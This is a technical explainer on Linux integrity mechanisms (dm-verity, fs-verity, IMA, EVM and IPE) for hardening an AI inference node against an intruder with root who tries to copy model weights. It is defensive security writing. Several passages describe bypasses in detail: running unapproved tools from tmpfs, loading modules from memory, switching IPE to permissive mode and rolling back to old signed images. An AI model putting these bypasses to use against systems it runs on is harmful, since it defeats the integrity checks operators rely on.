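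Root has also been able to remove the checks from a disk in use. *CVE-2022-2503 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how the device mapper reloaded its tables. Root could swap the dm-verity disk for an equivalent one, and until the next reboot the kernel would read blocks without checking them against the root hash, which was still correct. This let root bypass LoadPin, a kernel module that restricts drivers and firmware to the trusted disk. *CVE-2022-2503 kernel* (Sampaio, 2023) reports that the flaw was fixed in Linux 5.19-rc1.

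### Options that weaken or strengthen the check

An administrator chooses what the node does when a check fails:

| Option | Response to a bad block |
|---|---|
| None | Return an error to the program that asked for the block |
| `restart_on_corruption` | Restart the node |
| `panic_on_corruption` | Halt with a kernel panic |
| `ignore_corruption` | Log the problem and return the altered data anyway |

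Returning an error is enough to keep altered code from running. A restart or panic also interrupts whatever else an intruder is doing, but it lets anyone who can damage one block take the node out of service. A permanently damaged block can cause endless restarts, so the kernel documentation says `restart_on_corruption` needs support from other software to break the cycle. With `ignore_corruption`, dm-verity only logs the corruption. The root hash and its signature are the same in all four cases, so a valid signature does not show that the node is enforcing anything.

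dm-verity can also repair blocks damaged by disk faults, using forward error correction, which stores extra parity data and reconstructs damaged blocks from it. Two parity bytes for every 253 bytes of data add about another 0.8% to the image. The kernel checks each reconstructed block against the hash tree before using it, so an intruder who alters the parity data can prevent a repair but cannot get false data accepted.

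The option `check_at_most_once` weakens dm-verity's protection. Linux keeps recently read blocks in memory, discards some when it needs the space, and reads them from disk again later. Normally dm-verity checks a block each time Linux reads it from disk. With this option it checks only the first time, which saves work on slow devices. The documentation warns that dm-verity will then detect only offline tampering, meaning changes to the disk before the node first reads the block. A rented virtual machine's disk is usually a service that the cloud provider runs, and a malicious host could supply the correct block on the first read and an altered one on the second, so an inference node should leave the option off.

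### What the checks cost

*ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on verifiable machine learning across several organisations, compared sequential file system reads from a dm-verity disk in an Azure confidential VM with reads from an unprotected disk of the same type in an ordinary VM. Throughput was 62% lower from the dm-verity disk, and latency was 2.7 times as high. These figures include the overhead of the confidential VM, so they overstate dm-verity's own overhead by an unknown amount.

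The kernel patch *dm-verity* (Biggers, 2025) makes dm-verity hash two data blocks at once on processors that can do so efficiently, which nearly doubles hashing speed on some of them. Reads of data not yet in memory became roughly 35% faster, although Biggers cautions that the measurement "jumps around a lot". If hashing speed exactly doubled, a 35% gain would mean that hashing had previously taken about half the time of such a read.

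The hashing time hardly matters for the inference server program, because the node reads the program once and then runs it from memory. If a company stores model weights on a dm-verity volume, however, the node must hash all of them every time it loads the model, which can noticeably delay a restart. `check_at_most_once` would not help, because the delay comes from the first read.

### fs-verity and container images

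dm-verity suits a system image that changes as a whole. It does not suit a disk where software installs and removes individual files. fs-verity builds the same kind of tree for a single file, on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems. A program asks the kernel to enable it, and the kernel builds the tree, stores it with the file and makes the contents permanently read-only. From then on, the kernel checks each part of the file when it reads it from disk. It can also report the file's hash immediately, however large the file is.

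fs-verity computes that hash from the root hash of the tree, the file's size and a few other parameters. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the root hash alone would be ambiguous, because someone could make a small file whose contents are exactly the top hash block of a large one, and both files would have the same root hash.

fs-verity leaves more open than dm-verity does. It protects a file's contents but not its name, owner or permissions, and root can still delete the file and put another in its place. Something else has to compare the hash with an approved value. IMA and IPE can both do so. fs-verity can also check signatures itself, but the documentation advises great care with this feature. It verifies the signature of a file that has one, yet does not require files to use fs-verity at all, so an intruder can replace a signed file with an ordinary one.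 Root can also add certificates to its keyring.

These limits matter for containers, which are how many companies deploy their inference servers. A container image is a stack of archives called layers. The program containerd downloads the layers to a local store and unpacks them into the files that the container runs. Since version 2.0, containerd has enabled fs-verity on the downloaded layers if the file system supports it. Layers on other file systems, such as the widely used xfs, stay unprotected. If enabling fs-verity fails on a supported file system, containerd logs a warning and continues. containerd's *Using fs-verity for Content Integrity* presents the feature as protection against corruption and offline tampering, not against an intruder with root. containerd also does not check signatures, and the unpacked files are outside the protected store.

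A different containerd component avoids unpacking by converting each layer into a read-only disk image in the EROFS format and mounting that image directly. The container therefore runs from the file that fs-verity or dm-verity protects. With dm-verity, each layer gets its own hash tree and virtual disk. containerd's *EROFS Snapshotter* describes three modes, including "on" and "auto". In "on" mode, a layer without dm-verity data fails to mount. In "auto" mode, the default, such a layer mounts without any checks, so an intruder who can delete the small metadata file beside a layer can switch off its protection. The same file holds the root hash, so an intruder who can rewrite both the layer and the file can make them match, even in "on" mode. Preventing this requires a signature. Azure Linux with OS Guard, Microsoft's hardened system for running containers, requires one for container layers.

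fs-verity can also protect an entire operating system if one trusted file lists the hash of every other file. Red Hat offers this as "sealed images", a technology preview in version 10.2 of its enterprise Linux. The signed unified kernel image contains a hash that covers the complete directory tree, including names and permissions, and the hash of each file in it. The result is close to what dm-verity provides, but the system needs no fixed partition, and two versions of the image can share the files they have in common.

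### Storage outside the verified volume

A Linux node can't run from read-only storage alone because it needs to write logs, temporary files and settings. Microsoft's *Verity Image Recommendations* suggests adding a writable partition and replacing some files and directories on the verified disk with links to that partition. Red Hat's sealed images likewise leave out `/etc`, which holds settings, and `/var`, which holds changing data.

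On the example node, the intruder can save the copying tool to `/var`, a data disk or `/dev/shm`, a file system that exists only in memory, and run it from there. dm-verity doesn't check the tool because it isn't read from the protected volume, and checks on that volume continue to pass while the tool sends out the weights. To stop the tool, the node needs another rule, such as an IPE policy that permits execution only from verified volumes.

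Writable settings are a subtler problem. If `/etc` is writable, an intruder with root can add a line that starts the tool at every boot, or change the approved inference server's configuration without running any unapproved program. Builders can reduce the risk by keeping as many settings as possible on the verified image and clearing the rest at each restart, but changing a setting on the image then requires building a new one.

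### Old images with valid signatures

A signature on a root hash stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the image. An intruder who gains temporary control of a node can therefore restore an old image, restart, and exploit a flaw that the company has since fixed. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes this sequence on phones as the reason for rollback protection. dm-verity doesn't provide that protection, because the old image still matches its own root hash.

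How much the intruder can do depends on where the root hash comes from. If it is on the command line of a unified kernel image, each kernel image accepts only one disk image. To restore an old disk image, the intruder must also restore the old kernel image. SBAT or dbx can block that kernel image, and a verifier can reject the old value it produces in PCR 11. If the kernel accepts any root hash with a valid signature, the intruder can combine the current kernel with any disk image the company has ever signed. The boot measurements may then look normal, unless something also records the root hash in the TPM.

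A company can revoke a single image by its root hash. An early version of IPE, posted to the linux-audit mailing list, included an example rule that blocks execution from one named dm-verity volume. This rule has to come before any general rule that allows signed volumes, because IPE applies the first rule that matches. The company has to add a rule for every flawed release and deliver the updated list to each node.

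A minimum version number is easier to maintain, but the node must store it where an intruder cannot lower it. A TPM counter works because it can only increase. At the UAPI Group's *Image-based Linux summit* (2022), developers listed both TPM counters and SBAT entries for disk images as work still to be done.

Rollback protection also conflicts with administrators' wish to return a node to the previous version when an update fails. Many image-based systems keep that version on disk for this purpose, and Red Hat advertises built-in rollback as an advantage. A company that wants both can wait to raise the minimum version until the new image has run successfully for a while, but until then an intruder can return to the old image as easily as an administrator can.

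## IMA measurement: a record of every file executed

dm-verity does not record which programs a node has run, and it does not check files outside its own volume, such as a copying tool saved in `/var`. IMA measurement can do both, though it does not stop unapproved programs.

### From the request to the first instruction

Suppose the intruder runs the copying tool from `/var/tmp`. The kernel takes these steps:

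1. It opens the file and calls `ima_bprm_check`, a hook, which is a fixed point in the kernel's code where it hands control to IMA.
2. IMA compares the event with the rules of its policy. If no rule calls for a measurement, the tool runs without leaving an entry.
3. If a rule does, IMA reads the whole file and hashes it, unless it has already measured the file and nothing has changed.
4. IMA adds an entry with the hash and the path to the log, which it keeps in kernel memory.
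5. It hashes the entry and extends PCR 10 with the result.
6. The kernel starts the tool.

*ima_main.c*, the source file by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues that contains this hook, lists two others, one for files that a process maps into memory and one for files that it opens. The hook for programs runs as late as possible, when nobody can modify the file any more. The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* warns that a rule that measured the tool when a process opened it would leave time to change the file before it ran.

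If the TPM fails to extend the register, IMA reports this in the system's audit log, but the program still runs.

### Other events

A policy can cover more than programs:

| Name in the policy | Event |
|---|---|
| `BPRM_CHECK` | A program is about to run |
| `MMAP_CHECK` | A process maps a file, such as a shared library, into memory |
| `FILE_CHECK` | A process opens a file |
| `MODULE_CHECK` | The kernel loads a module |
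| `FIRMWARE_CHECK` | The kernel loads firmware for a device from a file |
| `KEXEC_KERNEL_CHECK`, `KEXEC_INITRAMFS_CHECK`, `KEXEC_CMDLINE` | The kernel loads another kernel, its initrd or its command line |
| `POLICY_CHECK` | Someone loads a new IMA policy from a file |
| `KEY_CHECK` | Someone adds a key to a keyring |
| `CRITICAL_DATA` | Security settings in kernel memory change |

The three kexec events matter because kexec starts a new kernel without going back through the firmware, so measured boot records nothing about that kernel and the PCRs keep their old values. To verify PCR 10 after the switch, a verifier also needs the earlier log, which the old kernel has to pass on. The old kernel copies the log when it loads the new kernel, which may be some time before the new kernel starts. Entries added in between are lost, and the log may then no longer match PCR 10.

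`CRITICAL_DATA` covers the state of the device mapper, including dm-verity. It can put a disk image's root hash in the record, so a verifier can detect an old image even if its signature is still valid.

Linux has separate system calls for loading a module from a file and from a block of memory. `MODULE_CHECK` covers only the call that takes a file, so root can avoid a log entry by loading the module from memory. The kernel's own signature check, which `module.sig_enforce` makes compulsory, works independently of IMA and can still reject the module.

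### A short policy

Each line of a policy is a rule with an action, such as `measure` or `dont_measure`, usually followed by conditions. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. For measurement, IMA uses only the first matching rule, so exceptions normally come first. Lines that start with # are comments.

```
# Skip /proc, whose files the kernel generates on request
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
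# Skip log files, which SELinux labels var_log_t
dont_measure obj_type=var_log_t
# Programs about to run
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
# Libraries and other files mapped as executable code
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
# Kernel modules and device firmware
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
# A replacement for the running kernel
measure func=KEXEC_KERNEL_CHECK
# Later policy files
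measure func=POLICY_CHECK
# dm-verity tables and other kernel state
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA
```

The number after `fsmagic` identifies a type of file system. `obj_type` refers to the label that SELinux, a Linux security module, attaches to every file. Neither exception has a `func` condition, so both apply to every event, including execution. IMA would therefore not record the execution of a program with a log file's label.

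IMA rules can select files by file system, owner or label, or by the account that uses them. They cannot select files by path, because a file can have several paths.

An intruder with root might try to load a policy that measures nothing. Whether this works depends on how the node got its current rules, according to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation. The kernel starts with a built-in policy, which `/etc/ima/ima-policy` can replace during boot. If the node doesn't have that file, the first policy that root loads later replaces the built-in one. If it does, later rules are added to the end of the list and can't override an earlier match. A kernel compiled without `CONFIG_IMA_WRITE_POLICY` accepts only one custom policy per boot, so loading it at startup prevents later changes. However, a malformed policy file stops the node from booting, and so can a rule that refers to an SELinux label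 that no longer exists.

### What the built-in policies leave out

A node that starts without an `ima_policy=` option has no rules and measures no files. The usual choice is `ima_policy=tcb`, named after the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which its security depends. It measures:

- every program that runs and every file mapped as executable code
- every file that root opens for reading
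- kernel modules, device firmware and IMA policy files

Another built-in policy, `critical_data`, adds changes to kernel settings. An administrator can combine the two.

The `tcb` policy begins with 13 `dont_measure` lines, each for one type of file system. Most of these file systems, such as `/proc` and those for SELinux and control groups, contain no stored files, only information that the kernel presents as files. But tmpfs holds ordinary files in memory. Many systems use it for `/tmp`, and measuring temporary files is of little use because nobody has approved hashes for them. However, `/dev/shm` is also a tmpfs, so the copying tool can run from there without a log entry. Moving the rule for programs above the tmpfs line closes this gap.

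On ordinary servers, `tcb` records too much because root constantly opens log files whose contents keep changing. Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* calls the built-in policies "not very useful on a general-purpose machine" and recommends custom rules. The example policy in openSUSE's *Notes about the IMA policy* starts from `tcb` and uses SELinux labels to exclude files that administrators usually don't want to measure. An inference node needs fewer exceptions because it runs few programs.

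### What a log entry contains

IMA calls the format of an entry a template. Every entry starts with a PCR number, a hash of the entry's data (the template hash) and the template's name. The rest depends on the template:

- `ima-ng`, the default, contains the file's hash, the name of the hash algorithm and the file's path.
- `ima-sig` adds the file's signature, if it has one, so a verifier can approve files by signer.
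- `ima-buf` contains data that did not come from a file, such as a kexec command line or a new key.

The template hash covers the path, so an intruder cannot rename the copying tool in the log unnoticed, whereas they could change shim's disk path in the firmware's log without detection. But the intruder can still give the tool a harmless name before running it, so a verifier should judge a file by its hash or signature and use the path only to investigate a failure.

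The first entry, `boot_aggregate`, links the log to measured boot. When IMA starts, it reads the boot PCRs and hashes their values together:

`boot_aggregate = H(PCR0 || PCR1 || ... || PCR9)`

The code for this entry, by Zohar and Hall, in *ima_crypto.c*, uses PCRs 0 to 7 if the hash is SHA-1 and 0 to 9 for any other hash. The comment above the code gives only 0 to 7, and the IMA documentation gives only 0 to 9. The code has worked this way since Linux 5.8, when a patch by Drocco (2020), in *ima*, added PCRs 8 and 9 to include GRUB's measurements of the kernel and its command line. Earlier kernels use 0 to 7 for every hash, unless the distributor has backported the patch.

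No version includes PCR 11, but a change to a unified kernel image still changes `boot_aggregate` through PCR 4.

### Three entries in PCR 10

A real log also lists the first system process and many libraries. Suppose that the example node's log contains only these three entries:

| Entry | File hash | Path | Template hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 | `boot_aggregate` | t1 |
| 2 | f2 | `/usr/bin/inference-server` | t2 |
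| 3 | f3 | `/var/tmp/copytool` | t3 |

The template hash of the third entry is, leaving out some bytes that mark where text ends:

`t3 = H(length || "sha256:" || f3 || length || "/var/tmp/copytool")`

PCR 10 starts at zero and takes these values:

```
Q1 = H(0  || t1)
Q2 = H(Q1 || t2)
Q3 = H(Q2 || t3)
```

The intruder now deletes the third line from the copy of the log that the node sends to the verifier. The verifier checks f1 against the boot PCRs, finds f2 on its list of approved programs and recomputes the register from the two remaining lines, getting Q1 and then Q2. The quote contains Q3, so the verifier rejects the log.

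Timing cannot explain the mismatch. The log and the register differ briefly each time IMA measures a file because IMA adds the log entry before it extends the register, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains. A log may therefore have more entries than the quote covers, but never fewer. The verifier replays the log until it reaches the quoted value and ignores any later entries, but replaying the shortened log never produces Q3.

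Replacing f3 with the hash of an approved program also fails, as long as the verifier computes t3 itself. If the verifier copies t3 from the log instead, the replay succeeds and the verifier accepts the false f3.

With current kernels, the verifier usually has to recompute each entry's hash from its contents. The log shows a SHA-1 template hash, but a TPM keeps a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash algorithm it uses, and the kernel extends the SHA-256 bank with a SHA-256 hash of the entry. Kernels before 5.8 instead padded the SHA-1 hash with 12 zero bytes and extended the SHA-256 bank with the result, according to a message from IMA's maintainer quoted by Levin (2020), in *[PATCH AUTOSEL 5.7 03/30] ima*. On those kernels, the link between an entry and the register is only as strong as SHA-1.

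### Measuring an unchanged file once

Hashing the same library for every process that used it would waste a lot of time, so IMA keeps track of which files it has measured. If the inference server restarts and its file has not changed, IMA does not hash the file again or add another entry.

When the last process that had a file open for writing closes it, IMA checks whether the file has changed. If it has, IMA discards the cached result and measures the file again at its next use. Many file systems keep a counter, `i_version`, that goes up whenever a file changes. File systems differ in how they report changes, and the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity/ima/ima_main.c, branch v7.1* (2026) lists a patch that makes IMA fall back on this counter. If IMA misses a change, the new contents run under the old entry, which is one way an attacker can exploit the cache.

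IMA also keeps a table of the entries it has logged and does not log an identical one again. Suppose the intruder replaces a script with an altered version, runs it and then restores the original. The log then has an entry for the original followed by one for the altered version, but gains no third entry when the original runs again. The last entry for a path may therefore not describe the file now there. The compile-time option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` makes IMA log duplicate entries.

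For the same reason, the log shows that a program ran at least once since boot, but not how often. An `ima-ng` entry also does not include a time or a user account, so investigators need other logs to find out when the copying tool ran and who started it.

### Files open for reading and writing at once

A hash is of little use if someone can change the file while IMA is reading it, or between the measurement and the use. IMA watches for two such cases and calls them violations:

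- With open writers, one process opens a file for reading while another already has it open for writing. The contents may change during the measurement.
- With time of measure, time of use (ToMToU), a process opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The contents may change after the measurement.

IMA does not block either process. It writes an entry whose template hash is all zeros and extends PCR 10 with all ones. When a verifier replays the log, it must replace that all-zero hash with all ones, or its computed value won't match PCR 10.

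The entry identifies the file but not what the reader read, so the verifier has to decide whether to accept it. Many violations are harmless. In the IMA documentation's example, root uses the search tool `grep` on the audit log while the audit service is writing to it. A violation on one of the inference server's libraries would be much more suspicious. Harmless violations can also fill the measurement log. IMA used to add a ToMToU record every time a process opened such a file for writing, but a change to the Linux kernel (2025) limits the number of these records.

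### Time and memory

Measurement slows down the first use of each file, because the kernel has to read all of it and then wait for the TPM. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues tested this in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), using a cloud that rents out whole physical servers. They compiled the Linux kernel as root, with and without IMA, under a policy that measured every program and every file that root read. They considered this an unrealistically hard test, because a compilation runs many programs and reads many files, but they saw no noticeable overhead with any number of threads. However, their chart has a logarithmic scale, which makes small differences hard to see. The test servers also had no TPM, so the researchers simulated its delays from measurements on another machine.

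Model weights are very large files that a node reads once and must load quickly. If the inference server runs as root under the `tcb` policy, IMA hashes every weight file before the server can read it. Hashing 500 GB of weights at an assumed 2 GB a second takes more than four minutes. Running the server under an ordinary account avoids the delay but leaves the weights unmeasured. With a `digest_type=verity` rule, IMA records the hash that fs-verity has already computed for the file. If the file has no fs-verity hash, IMA logs a violation.

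The log grows until the next reboot, and each kexec carries the old log forward. The IMA documentation estimates 300 bytes per entry, with about 5,000 entries at boot and up to 100,000 over time under a reasonable policy. That comes to 1.5 MB at boot and up to 30 MB over time, which hardly matters on a GPU server. A policy that measures constantly changing files can produce millions of entries, at 300 MB per million, and the verifier has to process them all.

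Patches by Roberto Sassu of Huawei, in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3* (2026), let a program with administrator rights remove log entries from kernel memory. The program can move the whole log to a separate list, save a copy and delete the list. It can also delete a chosen number of entries from the start of the log, such as those a verifier has already checked. By default, the kernel keeps the hashes of deleted entries to avoid logging duplicates. The option `ima_flush_htable` frees that memory too, but some entries may then be repeated.

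Trimming does not let an intruder hide the copying tool, because PCR 10 keeps its value. A verifier that has already checked the first 50,000 entries can store the register value it reached and continue from there. A verifier that expects a complete log will fail, which is why IMA's maintainer, Zohar (2025), in *[RFC][PATCH v2] ima*, warned that trimming would break existing verifiers. Someone also has to store the deleted parts and join them in the right order. If a part goes missing before the verifier has checked it, the verifier can't distinguish an accident from an attempt to hide something, and should treat the node as unverified.

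### Containers

Containers on a node share its kernel, so IMA records the programs they run in the same log as everything else on the node. The standard entries do not show which container ran a program. If several customers share the node, anyone who verifies one customer's container also has to read the other customers' entries.

Kernel developers have proposed IMA namespaces, which give each container its own log, but all the logs would share one register, PCR 10. If two containers extend it independently, each log records the order of its own entries but not how they interleave with the other's. Two logs of ten entries each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each gives a different PCR value. The proposal therefore turns off PCR extension for the containers' logs, so the TPM doesn't protect them.

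Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, solve this by giving each namespace a register in software, the nPCR. When a container produces an event e, the kernel extends that container's nPCR, writes the new value and the namespace's identifier to the host's log, and extends PCR 10 with that entry:

```
nPCR_new  = H(nPCR_old || e)
PCR10_new = H(PCR10_old || H(entry with nPCR_new and identifier))
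```

The verifier first replays the host's log and compares the result with the quote. It then replays the container's log and compares the result with the last nPCR value that the host recorded for that container. It does not need the other containers' logs. It may still infer what those containers run, because common images open the same files when they start and so produce recognisable nPCR values.

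Ferro and colleagues tested the design on a small computer with a modified Linux 6.0 kernel and containers that kept creating new files. The time to measure an event rose roughly in proportion to the number of containers, which had to wait for one another. Checking two logs added little to the total time, because the TPM took more than a second to produce each quote.

When a container closes, the kernel deletes its log. The host's log still contains the nPCR values, but nobody can work out from them which programs ran. An intruder could run the copying tool in a container and close the container before the next check. Ferro and colleagues suggest that a program outside the kernel save each log as its container closes.

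A company that owns every container on its inference nodes has less need to hide one container's log from another, so a simpler design that Ferro and colleagues compare with their own may be enough. It keeps a single log and labels each entry with its control group, the kernel's unit for managing a container's processes. This design also requires a modified kernel, but closing a container does not delete its entries.

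## IMA appraisal and IPE: refusing to run unapproved files

Two kernel mechanisms, IMA appraisal and IPE, can block the copying tool from running instead of only recording it. IMA appraisal compares each file with a hash or signature stored alongside it, while IPE checks where the file comes from.

### The approved value in security.ima

IMA appraisal uses the same hooks and policy file as measurement, with the action `appraise` instead of `measure`. It looks for the approved value in `security.ima`, an extended attribute that holds either a hash or a signature. Extended attributes are small named items that the file system keeps with a file but outside its contents.

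When the intruder starts the tool, the kernel hashes the file and checks the result against the attribute. If the attribute is missing or does not match, the kernel returns "Permission denied" and writes the reason to the audit log. openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm*, a guide to setting up appraisal, demonstrates this by deleting the attribute from the debugging program `strace`. Root can no longer run it, and the log records the cause as "missing-hash".

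A rule accepts a hash or a signature unless it includes `appraise_type`. This policy requires signatures on all code:

```
# Programs about to run, whoever owns or starts them
appraise func=BPRM_CHECK appraise_type=imasig
# Libraries and other files mapped as executable code
appraise func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC appraise_type=imasig
# Kernel modules, which may carry the signature at the end of the file
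appraise func=MODULE_CHECK appraise_type=imasig|modsig
# Later IMA policies
appraise func=POLICY_CHECK appraise_type=imasig
```

The second rule matters because someone can start an approved program loader and have it load the tool. The first rule would check only the loader.

Neither of the kernel's built-in appraisal policies is strict enough for an inference node. According to the Gentoo Wiki, `secure_boot` requires signatures only on modules, device firmware, kexec kernels and IMA policies, so it doesn't check ordinary programs. The other, `appraise_tcb`, covers every file that root owns, but it accepts stored hashes.

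### Why stored hashes do little against root

Stored hashes are meant for files that change, such as settings. If the kernel kept the old hash after an administrator edited a settings file, nobody could open the file again. The kernel therefore calculates a new hash when the last process writing to the file closes it. According to the IMA documentation, this happens even in enforce mode, for both new and existing files.

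An intruder with root can exploit this by saving the copying tool to `/var/tmp`. The kernel stores a correct hash with the file, so the hash matches when they run it. They could also write the attribute themselves, since computing a hash requires no secret. openSUSE's guide says that appraisal with plain hashes provides no real security on its own. Plain hashes still detect disk faults and changes by someone who did not update the attribute.

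### Signatures and keyrings

The private key should be kept on another machine, so that the kernel can check signatures but not create them. If root changes a signed program, the kernel leaves the old signature in place, and it no longer matches the file. An appraisal rule that also covers writing stops root from opening the file for writing. Copying a signature from an approved program to an unapproved one also fails, because the two files have different hashes.

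IMA looks for the matching public key in a keyring named `.ima`, which startup scripts normally fill from certificates in `/etc/keys/ima`. Root can add more certificates, but only if they are signed by a key in the built-in, secondary or `.machine` keyring. dm-verity also uses the built-in and secondary keyrings. The `.machine` keyring can contain Machine Owner Keys if the kernel was built to use them this way and Secure Boot is on.

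The restriction on new certificates applies only if the kernel is compiled with `INTEGRITY_TRUSTED_KEYRING`. According to openSUSE, without this option the startup scripts create a different keyring, and root can add any certificate to it.

Another keyring, `.blacklist`, holds revoked keys and file hashes. Since a 2023 change, the Linux kernel checks it by default during every appraisal. The company can therefore block one flawed program without replacing the key that signed it.

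Anyone who steals the private signing key can make IMA accept any program. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed those exact bytes. openSUSE's example signs every root-owned executable on the disk, which is quick but approves every file-copying program in the distribution. A company could instead sign only the programs the node needs and leave the distributor's key out of `.ima`.

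Two common exceptions in IMA policies would still let the copying tool run. openSUSE's example policy requires signatures only on files that root owns or runs, so that ordinary users can run programs they have built. On an inference node, a tool running under the inference server's account can read the weights without being root. The policy also skips tmpfs, as the kernel's built-in policies do, so unsigned programs can run from `/dev/shm`. openSUSE suggests that this exception exists for the initrd, because its archive format cannot store extended attributes and its programs would fail appraisal. After the node has left the initrd, the exception only weakens the policy.

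### Offline changes and EVM

IMA cannot protect a disk while another operating system is using it. An attacker who removes the disk from the node and connects it to their own machine can replace a settings file and store the new file's hash in `security.ima`. They can also change a signed program's metadata. For example, the attribute `security.capability` can give a program some of root's powers. If the attacker added CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE to a signed file-copying program, any account could use it to read the weights. The program's IMA signature would still be valid because it covers only the contents.

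EVM detects such changes using a second value, `security.evm`, which covers `security.ima`, the program's capabilities, any SELinux label, and the file's owner, group and permissions. This value doesn't cover the file's name, so a signed copy of `mv` renamed to `rm` still passes.

The value in `security.evm` is either an HMAC (a hash computed with a secret key) or a signature. The kernel holds the HMAC key while the node runs and updates the HMAC after each permitted change, so an HMAC suits files that change but protects their metadata only while the node is off. The kernel can't renew a signature, so a signature also protects metadata while the node runs, but only for files that should never change. A "portable" signature leaves out the numbers that identify the file on a particular disk, so software vendors can include it in packages.

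The HMAC prevents tampering only if attackers can't get its key. The TPM can encrypt the key, but according to the IMA documentation, the usual setup doesn't tie decryption to PCR values, although openSUSE says the encrypted key is accessible only after a trusted boot. Without that link, an attacker who boots another operating system on the same node can use the TPM to decrypt the key and then compute valid HMACs. The HMAC then protects only against someone who changes the disk on a different machine.

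### Version 3 signatures

Until recently, an IMA signature on an ordinary file covered only the file's hash. fs-verity computes its hashes differently, but they can have the same length, so the signature alone did not show which kind of hash the signer had approved. Version 3 signatures include this information:

```
version 2:   sign( H(file) )
version 3:   sign( H( type || algorithm || file hash ) )
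```

Kernel developers introduced version 3 in 2022 for fs-verity only. In April 2026, they extended it to ordinary files and EVM's portable signatures. They also let policies require it for ordinary files with `appraise_type=sigv3`. A rule with `imasig` accepts either version, so a company can re-sign its files before tightening the rule.

Zohar, who maintains IMA, gave a second reason for the change in a message quoted by Berger (2026). The developers wanted to add ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA hashes its input itself, so the kernel would have had to process each file twice. With version 3 signatures, ML-DSA processes only a few dozen bytes. Zohar (2026) submitted ML-DSA support for Linux 7.2, limited to version 3 signatures, in *[GIT PULL] integrity*.

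To enforce version 3 signatures fully, administrators must enable a separate EVM setting as well as require version 3 in the IMA policy, because IMA accepts an EVM signature when a file has no IMA signature. At first, IMA accepted any version of EVM signature in this case. Zohar pointed this out to Berger in March 2026, and Berger then added the EVM setting. The first release of the version 3 requirement also had a bug that made the kernel reject `sigv3` rules for modules and kexec images. Kumar (2026) fixed it in *[PATCH] ima*.

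### IPE: approving the source of a file

When someone tries to run a file, IPE checks properties that the kernel has established for itself and does not read `security.ima` or any other attribute. These properties include whether the file is on a dm-verity volume whose root hash has a valid signature, the root hash itself, whether the file came from the initrd, and the file's fs-verity hash or signature.

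An IPE policy for the example node could look like this:

```
policy_name=inference_node policy_version=1.2.0

# Refuse whatever no rule allows
DEFAULT action=DENY

# One withdrawn image, although its signature is valid
op=EXECUTE dmverity_roothash=sha256:<64 digits> action=DENY

# Programs and libraries on signed dm-verity volumes
op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW

# Kernel modules and device firmware on signed volumes
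op=KMODULE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

IPE uses the first rule that matches. IPE's `EXECUTE` operation covers both running a program and mapping a file as executable code, which need separate rules in IMA. According to IPE's design document in the Linux kernel documentation, administrators should need to know only that they want to restrict execution, not which system calls can lead to it.

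The default here also blocks operations that the policy does not mention, such as kexec. This is safe, but a newer kernel may add an operation that the node needs, and the policy would block it. To keep an old policy working with new kernels, an administrator can follow the documentation's approach of allowing everything by default and then denying each known operation separately. New operations then work after an update, but they remain unrestricted until someone revises the policy.

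A node also needs a policy before it has mounted the signed volume. The builder can compile a small policy into the kernel so that only programs from the initrd can run. A program in the initrd then mounts the volume and loads and activates the full policy. Without this boot policy, IPE does nothing until a program activates a policy.

### Policy updates and permissive mode

An intruder with root cannot load a policy of their own, because the kernel accepts only signed ones. The signer's certificate must trace back to a key compiled into the kernel or, if the kernel's build configuration allows it, to one in the secondary or platform keyring. According to the Linux kernel's commit history, Boccassi added support for those two keyrings in October 2024 because users of general distributions don't have the distributor's private key. He argued that this does not lower security, because the keys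 in those keyrings can already be used to approve kernels and modules.

A new version replaces the old policy completely and without a reboot. Loading a separately named policy does not activate it, and only one policy can be active at a time. An update must have a higher version number than the policy it replaces, so an intruder can't restore an older and weaker policy on a running node. But the kernel does not keep the version number across reboots. Someone who can reboot the node and act before the startup programs do can load any policy the company has ever signed. The documentation advises loading the current policy as soon as possible after boot.

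IPE also has a permissive mode, in which it logs violations but lets the files run. An administrator can select it with `ipe.enforce=0` on the kernel command line or through a control file on a running node. According to the Linux kernel documentation, writing to that file requires the capability CAP_MAC_ADMIN on nodes that also use SELinux or a similar system. Root normally has this capability and the write needs no signature, so an intruder with root can switch IPE to permissive mode and run the copying tool without changing the signed policy. The kernel logs the switch, but this helps only if the record reaches another machine before the intruder can delete it. Preventing the switch requires another control, such as an SELinux policy that withholds the capability from every program after startup.

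IMA is stricter in this respect, because its appraisal mode can't change without a reboot. The `ima_appraise=` option on the kernel command line offers four modes:

| Mode | What IMA does when a file fails |
|---|---|
| `enforce` | Blocks access; this is the default |
| `log` | Records the failure and allows access |
| `fix` | Stores a new hash, unless the file has a signature |
| `off` | Does not check files |

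When Secure Boot is on, the kernel ignores the three weaker modes. A compile-time setting can also remove the option to choose a mode, which leaves IMA permanently in enforce mode.

The IPE documentation lists several limits. IPE can't verify code that a program generates in memory, and it checks a script passed to an interpreter only if the interpreter requests the check from the kernel. It doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel, or against a malicious developer with access to a signing certificate. IPE also works poorly with package managers, because most distributions sign their packages but not the individual files inside, so IPE has nothing to check in a newly installed program.

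### The copying tool under each mechanism

The table assumes that IPE uses the policy above and that the IMA rules cover all programs except those on tmpfs. In each case the intruder has root but has not changed the kernel or switched IPE to permissive mode.

| Where the intruder puts the tool | IMA with hashes | IMA with signatures | IPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/var/tmp` | Runs | Refused | Refused |
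| Over an approved program | Runs | Refused | The volume is read-only |
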